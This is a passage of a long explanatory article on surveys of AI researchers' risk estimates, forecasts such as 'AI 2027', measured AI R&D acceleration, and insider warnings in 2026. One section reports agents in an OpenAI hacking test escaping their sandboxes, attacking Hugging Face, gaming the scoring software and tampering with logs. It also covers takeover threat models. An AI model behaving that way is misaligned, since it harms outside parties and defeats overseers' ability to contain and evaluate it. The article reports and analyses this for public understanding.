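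Researchers at the companies that build the most advanced systems publish less and less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its list, which probably pushes the results the other way. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on 25 interviews from August and September 2025, in which academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than people at the leading companies. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Company researchers may know more about unreleased systems, but they also work where belief in rapid progress is normal, so their absence could shift the survey's dates without making them wrong.

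### Other questions, other answers

In 2025 researchers led by Cian O'Donovan of University College London published a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which included an open question about what worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* No single topic dominated the answers. The most common ones that Responsible AI UK lists were malicious use at 11%, misuse at 10% and misinformation at 9%. The 3% and AI Impacts' 51% measure different things, since someone can put a 10% chance on catastrophe over the long run and still worry more about fraud this year.

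The two surveys agree about the order of concerns. Of AI Impacts' 2024 respondents, 83% said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, and fewer than half said the same of powerful AI with badly set goals. O'Donovan's survey, which people use to dispute the AI Impacts survey, had a response rate of 4%, so it has the larger non-response problem.

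An AAAI panel on the future of AI research reported in 2025 that 76% of 475 respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. In Field's survey, described earlier, a similar minority of 27% thought existing methods could do so. Field also found that respondents fell into two groups, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. The first group was less familiar with the ideas of safety research.

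Researchers who doubt that current methods will produce AGI do not necessarily think it is far away. In an online poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews, held from 1 to 9 October 2026, 52.4% thought AGI required a fundamental breakthrough and 66% thought it already existed or would exist within five years, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. If everyone answered both questions, at least 18% thought the breakthrough had already happened or would happen within five years.

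The Cybernews poll is weak evidence of anything more precise. Even a random sample of 103 would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, and Playtech does not say how Cybernews found its respondents or how many people refused. Anyone who had contributed to a machine learning paper, including one without peer review, could qualify. The poll also followed weeks of public warnings from people inside the AI companies. About six respondents said that superintelligence already exists, which suggests that some used their own definitions. A quarter said that recursive self-improvement already exists, which may partly reflect disagreement about how much human help the term allows.

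*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by contrast, chose its experts carefully. It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own. Of its 272 experts, 269 had worked on AI risk for at least two years. Only nine came from a leading AI company, and nearly four-fifths of those who gave a region were in North America or Europe.

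NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* describes what appears to be the same study and reports that, without more safeguards, the experts put a 10% chance on AI causing catastrophic harm within five years, defined as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. Hurricane Katrina did financial damage on that scale in 2005, so this figure is not comparable to AI Impacts' 10%, which refers to extinction or permanent disempowerment with no time limit. People who specialize in AI risk are well placed to compare risks, but their answers are less useful as evidence of how worried AI researchers are in general, since most of these specialists chose the work because they were worried.

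### Forecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, estimated various risks to humanity. Grace and colleagues report that the median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters, 3% among AI experts and 4.75% among specialists in existential risk. Months of discussion between the groups did little to bring their estimates closer.

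AI experts and superforecasters differed eightfold on the risk of extinction. The experts may understand something the superforecasters have missed, or the superforecasters may be better at resisting a vivid story. The tournament has since provided a small test of the two groups' judgement. AI experts gave about a 9% chance, and superforecasters about 2%, that a machine would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so in July 2025. Both groups had underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. The result favours the experts on the speed of AI progress, but it is only weak evidence about extinction, which depends on much more than machines' mathematical ability.

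By 2026 superforecasters were no longer more cautious than experts, at least on some measures. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey that asked when AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The median expert gave an even chance of this by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. For its AGI question, the institute defined AGI as a machine better than nine in ten professionals at every mainly non-physical occupation. Among panel members who assumed this would happen this century, experts put it at 2050 and superforecasters at 2047.

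Those AGI dates are predictions of when most members of the institute's panel, called LEAP, will agree that AGI exists. The institute asks the question this way because there may be no objective way to tell. Such forecasts are easy to misread. An earlier LEAP question asked members which of several scenarios would best describe AI in 2030, and the report originally said that the experts put a 23% chance on the "rapid" scenario. Critics noticed the error, and a later note on *Introducing LEAP* gives the correct reading, which is that the average expert thinks 23% of the panel will choose that scenario. An expert who is certain that progress will not be rapid, but who expects a quarter of the panel to misjudge it, would give almost the same answer as one who thinks there is a one-in-four chance of rapid progress.

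### Guessing what colleagues think

When researchers tell a journalist what "the field" believes, they are usually relying on the colleagues they know. In 2022 Julian Michael and colleagues tested how accurate such impressions are in the NLP Community Metasurvey. They asked researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the part of AI that deals with human language, whether they agreed with a series of controversial statements and what share of their colleagues would agree.

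Some guesses were far off. Respondents predicted that 47% would agree that scaling up existing techniques could solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17% did. Believers in scaling were famous and well funded at the time, and respondents seem to have mistaken their prominence for popularity. Grace told *TIME* that the debate on extinction has a similar problem, because the loudest researchers online give a misleading impression of what others think.

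In the metasurvey, 36% of the 327 respondents thought it plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a disaster this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. About one in twenty of the researchers the survey was meant to cover responded, so it has the same non-response problem as the others. But non-response does not easily explain the mistaken guesses about colleagues, because respondents were guessing about their own group. The finding applies to both sides of the AI dispute. In 2015, LeCun said that most people who feared a superintelligence removing its own safeguards were not AI researchers, but the profession had hardly been surveyed by then.

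### The experts' record

Grace and colleagues warn that AI researchers are experts in AI research, not in forecasting it. Their respondents' record partly supports this. Of the 18 tasks that appeared in both the 2016 and 2023 surveys, 15 had later expected dates in 2023 and three had earlier ones, although the expected date for HLMI had moved closer. The 2016 forecasts may have been too optimistic about many individual tasks and too pessimistic about HLMI, or the reverse.

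Short-term accuracy does not show who is right about the long term. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared people who expected HLMI by 2030 with people who expected it later, and found that both groups predicted 2025 about equally well. Those with later dates scored slightly higher, but the difference could easily be chance. The two groups mostly agree about next year's benchmark scores but disagree about whether high scores will lead to machines that can do whole jobs.

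Sociologically minded critics of these surveys often cite evidence that experts forecast poorly. Breezy Scroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction* quotes Émile Torres as saying that polls of AI experts "don't have a good track record", and reports that research from 2012 found experts' long-term predictions no more accurate than the public's. This research is almost certainly a paper by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, who later, with a third researcher, judged Dreyfus a better forecaster than the scientists at Dartmouth.

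Armstrong and Sotala examined 95 published predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third placed it between 15 and 25 years after the prediction was made. The experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, and both looked like older predictions that had already failed. Most of the predicted dates had not yet come, so Armstrong and Sotala could not test whether experts were more accurate. But if expertise helped people predict the date, the experts' predictions should have differed from the non-experts'.

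The same test gives a less clear answer for the AI Impacts surveys. In 2016 respondents placed an even chance of HLMI 45 years ahead. The distance fell to 38 years in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 18 in 2024. The expected date therefore moved 19 years earlier in eight years, whereas a habit of answering "about twenty years" would have moved it one year later every year. Respondents were reacting to something other than habit, but the latest distance does fall within the 15 to 25 years that both experts and laypeople have always preferred.

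## Forecasts of superintelligence against measured progress, 2025–2026

In April 2025 two groups published forecasts that readers could begin comparing with events almost at once, unlike most of the long-range answers in the surveys, which nobody can check for decades. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI the year before, wrote "AI 2027" with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, then both at Princeton University, wrote "AI as Normal Technology".

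### A feedback loop and a slow economy

"AI 2027" is a month-by-month story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, that uses its AI systems to do AI research. It tracks how many times faster the company's algorithms improve than they would if its staff worked without AI. This multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027, 4 in March and about 50 by September, and superintelligence follows around the end of the year. The story has two endings, one in which the companies keep racing and the machines kill nearly everyone, and another in which they slow down and a small committee keeps control. As in the growth model described earlier, the timetable depends on whether better AI speeds up research enough to outweigh the rising difficulty of each advance.

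Narayanan and Kapoor counted even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word did not imply that AI was unimportant. They distinguished between inventing a method, building products with it, and the changes people and companies must make before a product has much effect. Factory owners could buy electric motors for decades before electricity did much for their output, because they first had to redesign their buildings and working methods. For similar reasons, Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to take decades to transform the economy and to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They thought people could keep control of very capable systems, and that supervising them would become a growing share of human work.

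In November 2025, members of both groups published a joint essay in the magazine *Asterisk*. They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until someone built a machine that could match people at nearly everything, and that the effects would not be normal if this happened soon. They still disagreed about whether it would happen soon.

### How the "AI 2027" timetable moved

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. They found that most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule, but the quantities they could measure had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the events the scenario placed at the end of 2027 would happen around spring 2029.

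Kokotajlo then brought his central date for an "automated coder" forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). The update defines an automated coder as an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for coding.

Part of the change came from new measurements. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, publishes a "time horizon" for each model, which is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take skilled people. Kokotajlo now thought the horizon was doubling every four months rather than every five and a half. The rest was partly judgement. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, so he decided that an automated coder would need an 80% success rate on tasks one year long, rather than three. With a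 four-month doubling time, that decision alone brings the date forward by about six months.

By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the method had "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now preferred to estimate how much AI speeds up programmers and extrapolate that speedup. Their forecast dates became slightly earlier.

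The largest change in the forecasts came on 10 November, after METR had examined Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic by about 1.7 times, five months ahead of the "AI 2027" scenario. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%. Now they all thought one would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. Their revised forecast therefore depends heavily on the accuracy of METR's estimate.

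### The figures from Anthropic

Anthropic rates its research work on a six-level scale, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the safety organisation Apollo Research, collects the results. Claude "led" 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and humans still supervise the work that Claude "leads". By November, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code the company merged.

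The index does not measure how fast Anthropic's models improve. Claude could lead a quarter of the work without speeding up that improvement, if that quarter was never the bottleneck. Anthropic's safety policy has a separate threshold for speed. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute the change to AI. As of September, the company had found no sustained doubling.

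METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and said the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR's staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks, from August to October, with access to internal test scores and about fifteen employees. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) and Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) report several other figures from the same assessment, which measure different things.

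| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 12 times | How much more productive staff said the best internal model made them, in informal polls on the office chat system |
| 1.9 times | Growth of Anthropic's index of test scores since October 2025, compared with growth before then, including unreleased models |
| 1.7 times | An earlier company estimate, made before the newest internal models |
| 1.4 times | Acceleration when the data include other companies' models |
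| 1.1 to 2.9 times | The range of results from different ways of analysing the tests |

METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence because staff answered quickly and a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had already judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion and that the report's staff survey provided little evidence.

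The index is better evidence, but it covers tasks that are easy to mark and may exaggerate real improvement. METR also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look impressive. The apparent acceleration also depends heavily on the newest models. The blogger thezvi acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anyone looking only at released models can argue that there was one jump, with Claude Mythos, and no lasting change of pace.

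METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that rising spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it. Both findings could be right, because companies also spend money on hiring, experiments and data. Anthropic was catching up with its rivals during part of the period, which may be why the estimate falls when other companies' models are included.

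Outsiders cannot resolve this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and might give competitors "a roadmap" for going faster. This is plausible as a safety reason, but withholding the details also suits Anthropic's business interests.

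Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, two weeks after the report. A company about to sell shares benefits from the impression that its research is accelerating, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* treats Anthropic's warnings as marketing. But METR reached its own conclusions and was stricter than Anthropic on one point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

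On 10 November Anthropic told investors in a filing that it had met its threshold for a doubling. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the company based this on what it expected from future models. The day before, Anthropic had said, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts expectations as well as observations. But the filing is partly a forecast, so it is weaker evidence than a measurement would be.

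Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing personally and had not seen the unredacted report, argued that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. If AI doubled the pace of progress only once, ten years of progress at the old rate would take five years, which is not an intelligence explosion. METR saw no major bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next twelve months, but it was not confident, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the work.

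Cotra, thezvi and "AI 2027" all drew on the same METR report, and Cotra thanks Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote "AI 2027", for comments. Their agreement therefore adds little evidence beyond the report itself.

### Sixteen minutes or forty hours

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that works under human direction on well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its November update, *Research acceleration*, shows that human direction still matters. Between March and October, the estimated share of research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for those that take four to eight. Agents succeeded at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs but only 25% of the work of writing code for serving finished models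 to users.

OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of the team's headcount. Taken literally, that means sixty people with agents are worth a hundred without, so each person with agents is worth about 1.7 without. This estimate is still the opinion of people who may enjoy the tools, but it is far below the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported.

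In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the novelist and technology investor Ramez Naam argues that forecasts and test scores overstate the length of task AI can complete. He compares them with the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time on real work inside AI companies. He finds that this is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for badly specified tasks and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. By his calculation, estimates based on test scores are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google, and the original "AI 2027" curve is more than 100 times too long. Naam also criticises a chart by Benjamin Todd of the charity 80,000 Hours that puts the best models at tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

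Part of this gap comes from how task length is defined. METR uses the time a generally skilled programmer would need, but an expert who knows the code might be up to ten times faster. If the full tenfold difference applied, OpenAI's 33-fold gap would shrink to about threefold, which is less than two doublings of the horizon. Even a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings, or a little over two years if the horizon doubles every four months.

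Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing. OpenAI's own figures suggest why. METR usually fits a curve in which the odds of success fall by a constant factor each time the task doubles in length. Drawing that curve through OpenAI's two results for each month gives these approximate horizons:

| Rate of success | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
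| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 25% | 2.5 hours | 12 hours |

A curve fitted to two points is crude, and the 80% row extrapolates far beyond tasks that take hours. But that row agrees with Naam's finding that the 80% horizon grew slowly. At 50% success, OpenAI's horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's tests. Agents have become much better at sometimes completing long tasks, but only slightly better at reliably completing short ones.

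"AI 2027" is ahead of schedule on one measure and far behind on another. This is possible because AI assistants can speed up researchers without being able to work alone for long, and Anthropic's staff told METR that the gains came mainly from assistance. But for the scenario to continue on schedule, the assistants have to take over the researchers' work.

Pistillo and colleagues explain the pressure to let AI models work without waiting for people. Anthropic reports that about 80% of the time in Claude sessions is spent waiting for a person. At that rate, making the model ten times faster would shorten a 100-minute session to 82 minutes, while removing the waiting would shorten it to 20.

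Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to work increasingly as supervisors. At Anthropic, automatic monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and staff read about 50 of them. Apollo infers that companies are also handing over high-level decisions about safety and release to AI, but its evidence doesn't support that. Later in the same paper, Apollo says that decision-making is the least advanced part of the process and that people still make the consequential choices.

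### Work that a program cannot mark

On 20 November METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added longer and more open-ended tasks to its earlier tests. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at work that needs judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

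Developers have improved AI's coding and mathematical abilities largely through reinforcement learning, which needs a quick and reliable way to tell which attempts worked. A program can check whether software passes its tests, but it may take years to find out whether a research direction was good.

Automatic checking also makes unreliable systems useful. If an agent succeeds at a task a quarter of the time, ten independent attempts give a 94% chance of at least one success. When a program can recognise success, nobody has to read the failures. Without one, a person has to examine all ten attempts, which may take longer than doing the task. AI can therefore progress rapidly on hard mathematics while remaining frustrating to use for office work.

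Kapoor welcomed the new tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. The result fits what he and Narayanan wrote in 2025 about the gap between test scores and useful work. Their main forecast is of slow change across the economy over decades, so eighteen months of evidence cannot confirm it. No economy has yet grown at the unprecedented rates that some believers in superintelligence expect, but neither side would have predicted such growth by 2026.

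The evidence on research speed counts more strongly against the view that AI will take decades to spread through society, but does not refute it. AI can spread most easily in AI companies, because their staff build the tools and can check much of the work automatically. Even if AI has doubled the pace of research there, hospitals and courts may still take decades to reorganise. Whether they have that long depends on whether research keeps accelerating.

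### Pinker's predictions and Alexander's reply

In October 2026 Scott Alexander challenged the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate about AI. Pinker declined in an open letter that gave four arguments against fears of superintelligence. Alexander, a co-author of "AI 2027", was defending his own forecast when he answered.

Pinker argued that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a quantity that can be extrapolated from animals to people to machines. He regards an intelligent system as a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. His criticism of treating intelligence as a quantity resembles Susan Schneider's objection to a single scale of intelligence.

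Alexander answered that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word, and that a later model will be more intelligent still. He cited research in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in AI systems' scores on different tests, and other research that found similar general factors in animals. He also mentioned a 2017 joke paper that "proved" no machine could be larger than a person because things can be large in some ways and small in others, even though a cruise ship is bigger than a person.

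The comparison counters the claim that general superiority makes no sense. It is less effective against the claim about observation and experiment, because a mind better than ours in every respect might still have to wait for the results of a drug trial. The 80% figure comes from tests that people chose because they could grade them, so it is weaker evidence about abilities such as choosing a research direction, where METR found the models lagging.

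Alexander's list of Pinker's earlier predictions is more damaging. In 2022 the language model GPT-3 could not work out how many trophies were on a table after someone added one to the two already there. Alexander predicted that larger models would overcome such failures, and Pinker guessed that they would not. GPT-4, released the following year, could do the sum. In 2023 Pinker pointed out that models could not infer that a person alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and doubted that they would "improve exponentially".

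Other sceptics made the same mistake, including Gary Marcus in his 2022 article "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". They described the errors of current systems, usually accurately, but presented them as limits of the method. Dreyfus had a stronger case in 1965 because he went beyond listing errors and argued why the programs of the time would not improve.

### Speed and scale

By late 2026 careful sceptics had largely given up that kind of prediction. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, published on 22 November, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) describes himself as a responsible sceptic, but accepts that deep learning has not stalled and that machines could in principle replicate any human ability. His essay cites a computer-checked proof that appears to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which carries a million-dollar prize. It also describes a proof of the Riemann hypothesis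 that an Anthropic mathematician found with Claude and that others have since verified.

Williams summarises what he doubts in three claims, all of them about the next few years:

- AI will automate most of the work of building better AI, and progress will accelerate dramatically.
- This will quickly produce systems far more capable than the best people at virtually every mental task.
- Those systems will transform the world very shortly after they arrive.

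Each claim combines a direction with a speed and a scale. Williams thinks the strongest sceptical arguments don't show that AI is heading in a different direction, but at most that self-improvement will be slower than believers expect, that superintelligence will be more uneven and less powerful, and that its effects will arrive more gradually. He counts Pinker and Narayanan among the responsible sceptics but finds none of their arguments decisive, so he thinks governments should plan for the possibility that the believers are right.

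Large disagreements remain. In Mounk's interview *Dan Williams on Why AI (Probably) Won't Kill Us*, Williams said that the AI revolution would be at least as big as the Industrial Revolution and much faster. A sceptic can now believe that and still disagree about how fast the change will come and whether people could control the machines. Over thirty years, people could retrain, pass laws and correct early mistakes, as they did with factories, but many of those corrections would come too late if most of the change took three.

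Williams's most general reason for doubt is that changes on this scale almost never happen, so a claim that one will happen within a few years needs extraordinary evidence. That is a fair starting point for judging whether AI will transform the world, but a much weaker objection to the claim that AI has doubled the pace of research at one company, which would be unusual but not extraordinary. Anthropic already has the evidence that could settle this narrower claim, but has withheld most of it.

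## Warnings from inside the companies reach the public, July–November 2026

In late 2025, people who feared a machine takeover seemed to be losing the argument in Washington. OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed many users, and investors were talking about a bubble. According to *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, an article in the newsletter Obsolete, President Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Within a year, members of Congress had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, and some of the loudest calls for restraint came from employees of the companies trying to build it.

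### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 AI agents. Each agent had its own sandbox, a sealed environment meant to keep it from reaching other computers. The agents got out and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

OpenAI invited METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, to investigate. Greenblatt (2026) summarises their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Within four hours the agents had developed a cheat that worked throughout the test. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring software into accepting it, and also tried to tamper with logs. SmartMania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*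 likewise says that the agents joined the attack mainly to find out how the test marked them and to fool it.

The attack bears on the argument between Russell and LeCun. LeCun had claimed in 2019 that existential threats "have to be explicitly designed as such". Nobody designed these agents to attack Hugging Face, and the investigators could explain the agents' behaviour without supposing a drive to dominate. The agents broke into another company's computers to raise their score, which is the kind of behaviour Russell and Omohundro had predicted. But OpenAI had set the agents hacking exercises, so the attack shows less about agents doing ordinary office work.

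The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2026) drew a stronger conclusion in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, a series of lectures from November. He argued that the incident followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. He said it differed mainly in that the agents did not treat people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. Those are large differences, since sceptics mostly doubt that machines would behave in exactly those ways. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and thought there might not be another.

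In July, hundreds of AI employees also signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter calling for a slowdown. The attack probably changed more minds. *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (Pariser, 2026) describes a conference in Berkeley that autumn where the leader of one AI lab said the attack had substantially increased his concern about losing control of AI.

### A resignation and its replies

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that those who build AI sincerely fear it "could kill us all" by 2030. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reported that his statement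 had received more than 125 million views.

Coxon was more precise in interviews. He told CNN that current models posed no risk of extinction because they were not intelligent enough to outsmart people on that scale, according to International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. He feared a later system that improved itself faster than people could supervise it. He did not expose a hidden accident. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he expected the pressure to race to make companies cut corners.

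The replies made the story much bigger. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years at more than 10%. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected statements from nine people in the industry. Anna Wang of Anthropic, who had also worked at Google DeepMind, said the fear was common among her peers. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI did not know what probability to give literal extinction, but thought humanity would be "quite lucky" to find a safe path at the present pace. Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, according to Chivers's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

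Alexander Turner, who had proved theorems about why machines might avoid being switched off, confirmed that many researchers thought they were building something that could kill everyone. But not every resignation from an AI company reflects that fear. Turner had left DeepMind in June, and Down To Earth's *‘We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans’* links his departure to the company's policy on "killer drones", a danger that does not depend on superintelligence.

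These replies are good evidence that the fear is sincere. They are a poor guide to how many people share it, because colleagues who thought Coxon was wrong had less reason to reply. Hubinger's most informative statement was that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Nobody can check his 10% figure, but he knows well what his own team has and has not worked out.

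### Pacing, and what it meant

On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" that companies should limit how fast their models gain abilities. According to Kommersant's *Politico*, a Russian news report, he feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of escaped models might take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk publicly backed him, and Altman promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access that employees have.

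OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models the same month, although OpenAI held back a more powerful one. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and DeepMind, was unimpressed. "Their version of pacing the frontier is 'don't speed up a lot'," he told Reuters, in an article The Jerusalem Post published as *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

Down To Earth gives three reasons why companies that fear extinction keep building. They expect the benefits to outweigh the risks, they think nobody can learn to make dangerous AI safe without building it, and they believe a less responsible rival would get there first. An agreement to slow down would address the third reason, but Kommersant points out that American antitrust law might treat one between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as collusion. Irving thinks the companies exaggerate the difficulty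 of coordinating, because any of them could stop on its own. But one company stopping would reduce the total danger much less if the others carried on at full speed.

Hinton warned that Congress had "maybe a year" left to act, according to Common Dreams.

### Twelve interviews

At the end of September, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies what AI systems can do and why they do it, began publishing video interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Neel Nanda of DeepMind put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 10% or more and called that figure "ridiculously high". Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe of OpenAI described the companies as racing each other blindfolded.

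The numbers people gave that autumn sound alike but refer to different events.

| Speaker | Estimate | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | More than 10% | AI kills all humans within ten years |
| Hinton | 10–20% | AI wipes out humanity |
| Nanda | At least 10% | AI causes human extinction |
| Irving | About 50% | Human extinction |
| Christiano | About 50% | AI takes over, if people build it as fast and as easily as they can |

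Only Hubinger set a deadline. Christiano's figure is the chance of a takeover, which some people might survive, if the world takes no extra precautions. He thinks realistic precautions would lower the risk but still leave it exceptionally high.

Palisade admits that its interviews are not representative. It approached people through its own contacts, people with something to say were the most likely to agree, and safety team members are over-represented. It had recorded 22 interviews and published 12 by the time SmartMania reported on them. Nanda's 10% equals the median in AI Impacts' latest survey of researchers, although the survey question also counted permanent disempowerment. Irving's estimate is far above both the median and the average, so anyone who watched only the videos would probably overestimate how worried researchers are.

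The interviews are more useful for explaining why people who hold such views stay or leave. Nanda said he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risk. Jeffrey Ladish, the only former Anthropic employee in the series, left because he thought AI needed real government oversight. Rosie Campbell, a former policy researcher, told Reuters that before she left OpenAI in 2024, it had become harder to influence the direction of the technology. Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale* reports that Mary Phuong of DeepMind told viewers to distrust her because the lab pays her.

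### "Superintelligence is arriving"

By November warnings were coming from Meta, which had usually sounded more optimistic. In August its head, Mark Zuckerberg, called it "surprising" that other developers' talk was so "filled with doom", and proposed "delivering superintelligence to everyone" to keep power in balance. On 22 November Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, posted that "superintelligence is arriving" and that the next year would matter greatly for humanity's future.

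Wang was reacting to the announcement of the Riemann proof made with Claude. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*, mathematicians had not yet checked the proof, and Wang's post had more than eight million views in half a day. Wang inferred that models would clearly be intelligent enough to automate all of AI research. He wrote that the remaining gaps were "no longer intelligence" but "domain-specific know-how, plumbing and experimentation" (quoted in TheWrap, *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*).

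Sceptics would say that this list supports much of their argument. Chollet and Thorstad had argued for years that bottlenecks outside a machine's intelligence would slow it down, and Pinker had argued that a machine could learn about the world only by experiment. Mathematics has unusually few of these obstacles, because a proof needs no laboratory, so even a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis is weak evidence of how fast AI will advance in medicine.

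### Politicians take up the word

Television and social media carried the warnings beyond the industry. Coxon appeared on CNN and the BBC, and Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that a 10% chance of extinction was a reasonable estimate. Jon Favreau, a former speechwriter for Barack Obama, and the conservative commentator Megyn Kelly demanded action after Wang's post. The journalist Jemele Hill compared the situation to the point in a disaster film where nobody listens to the scientist.

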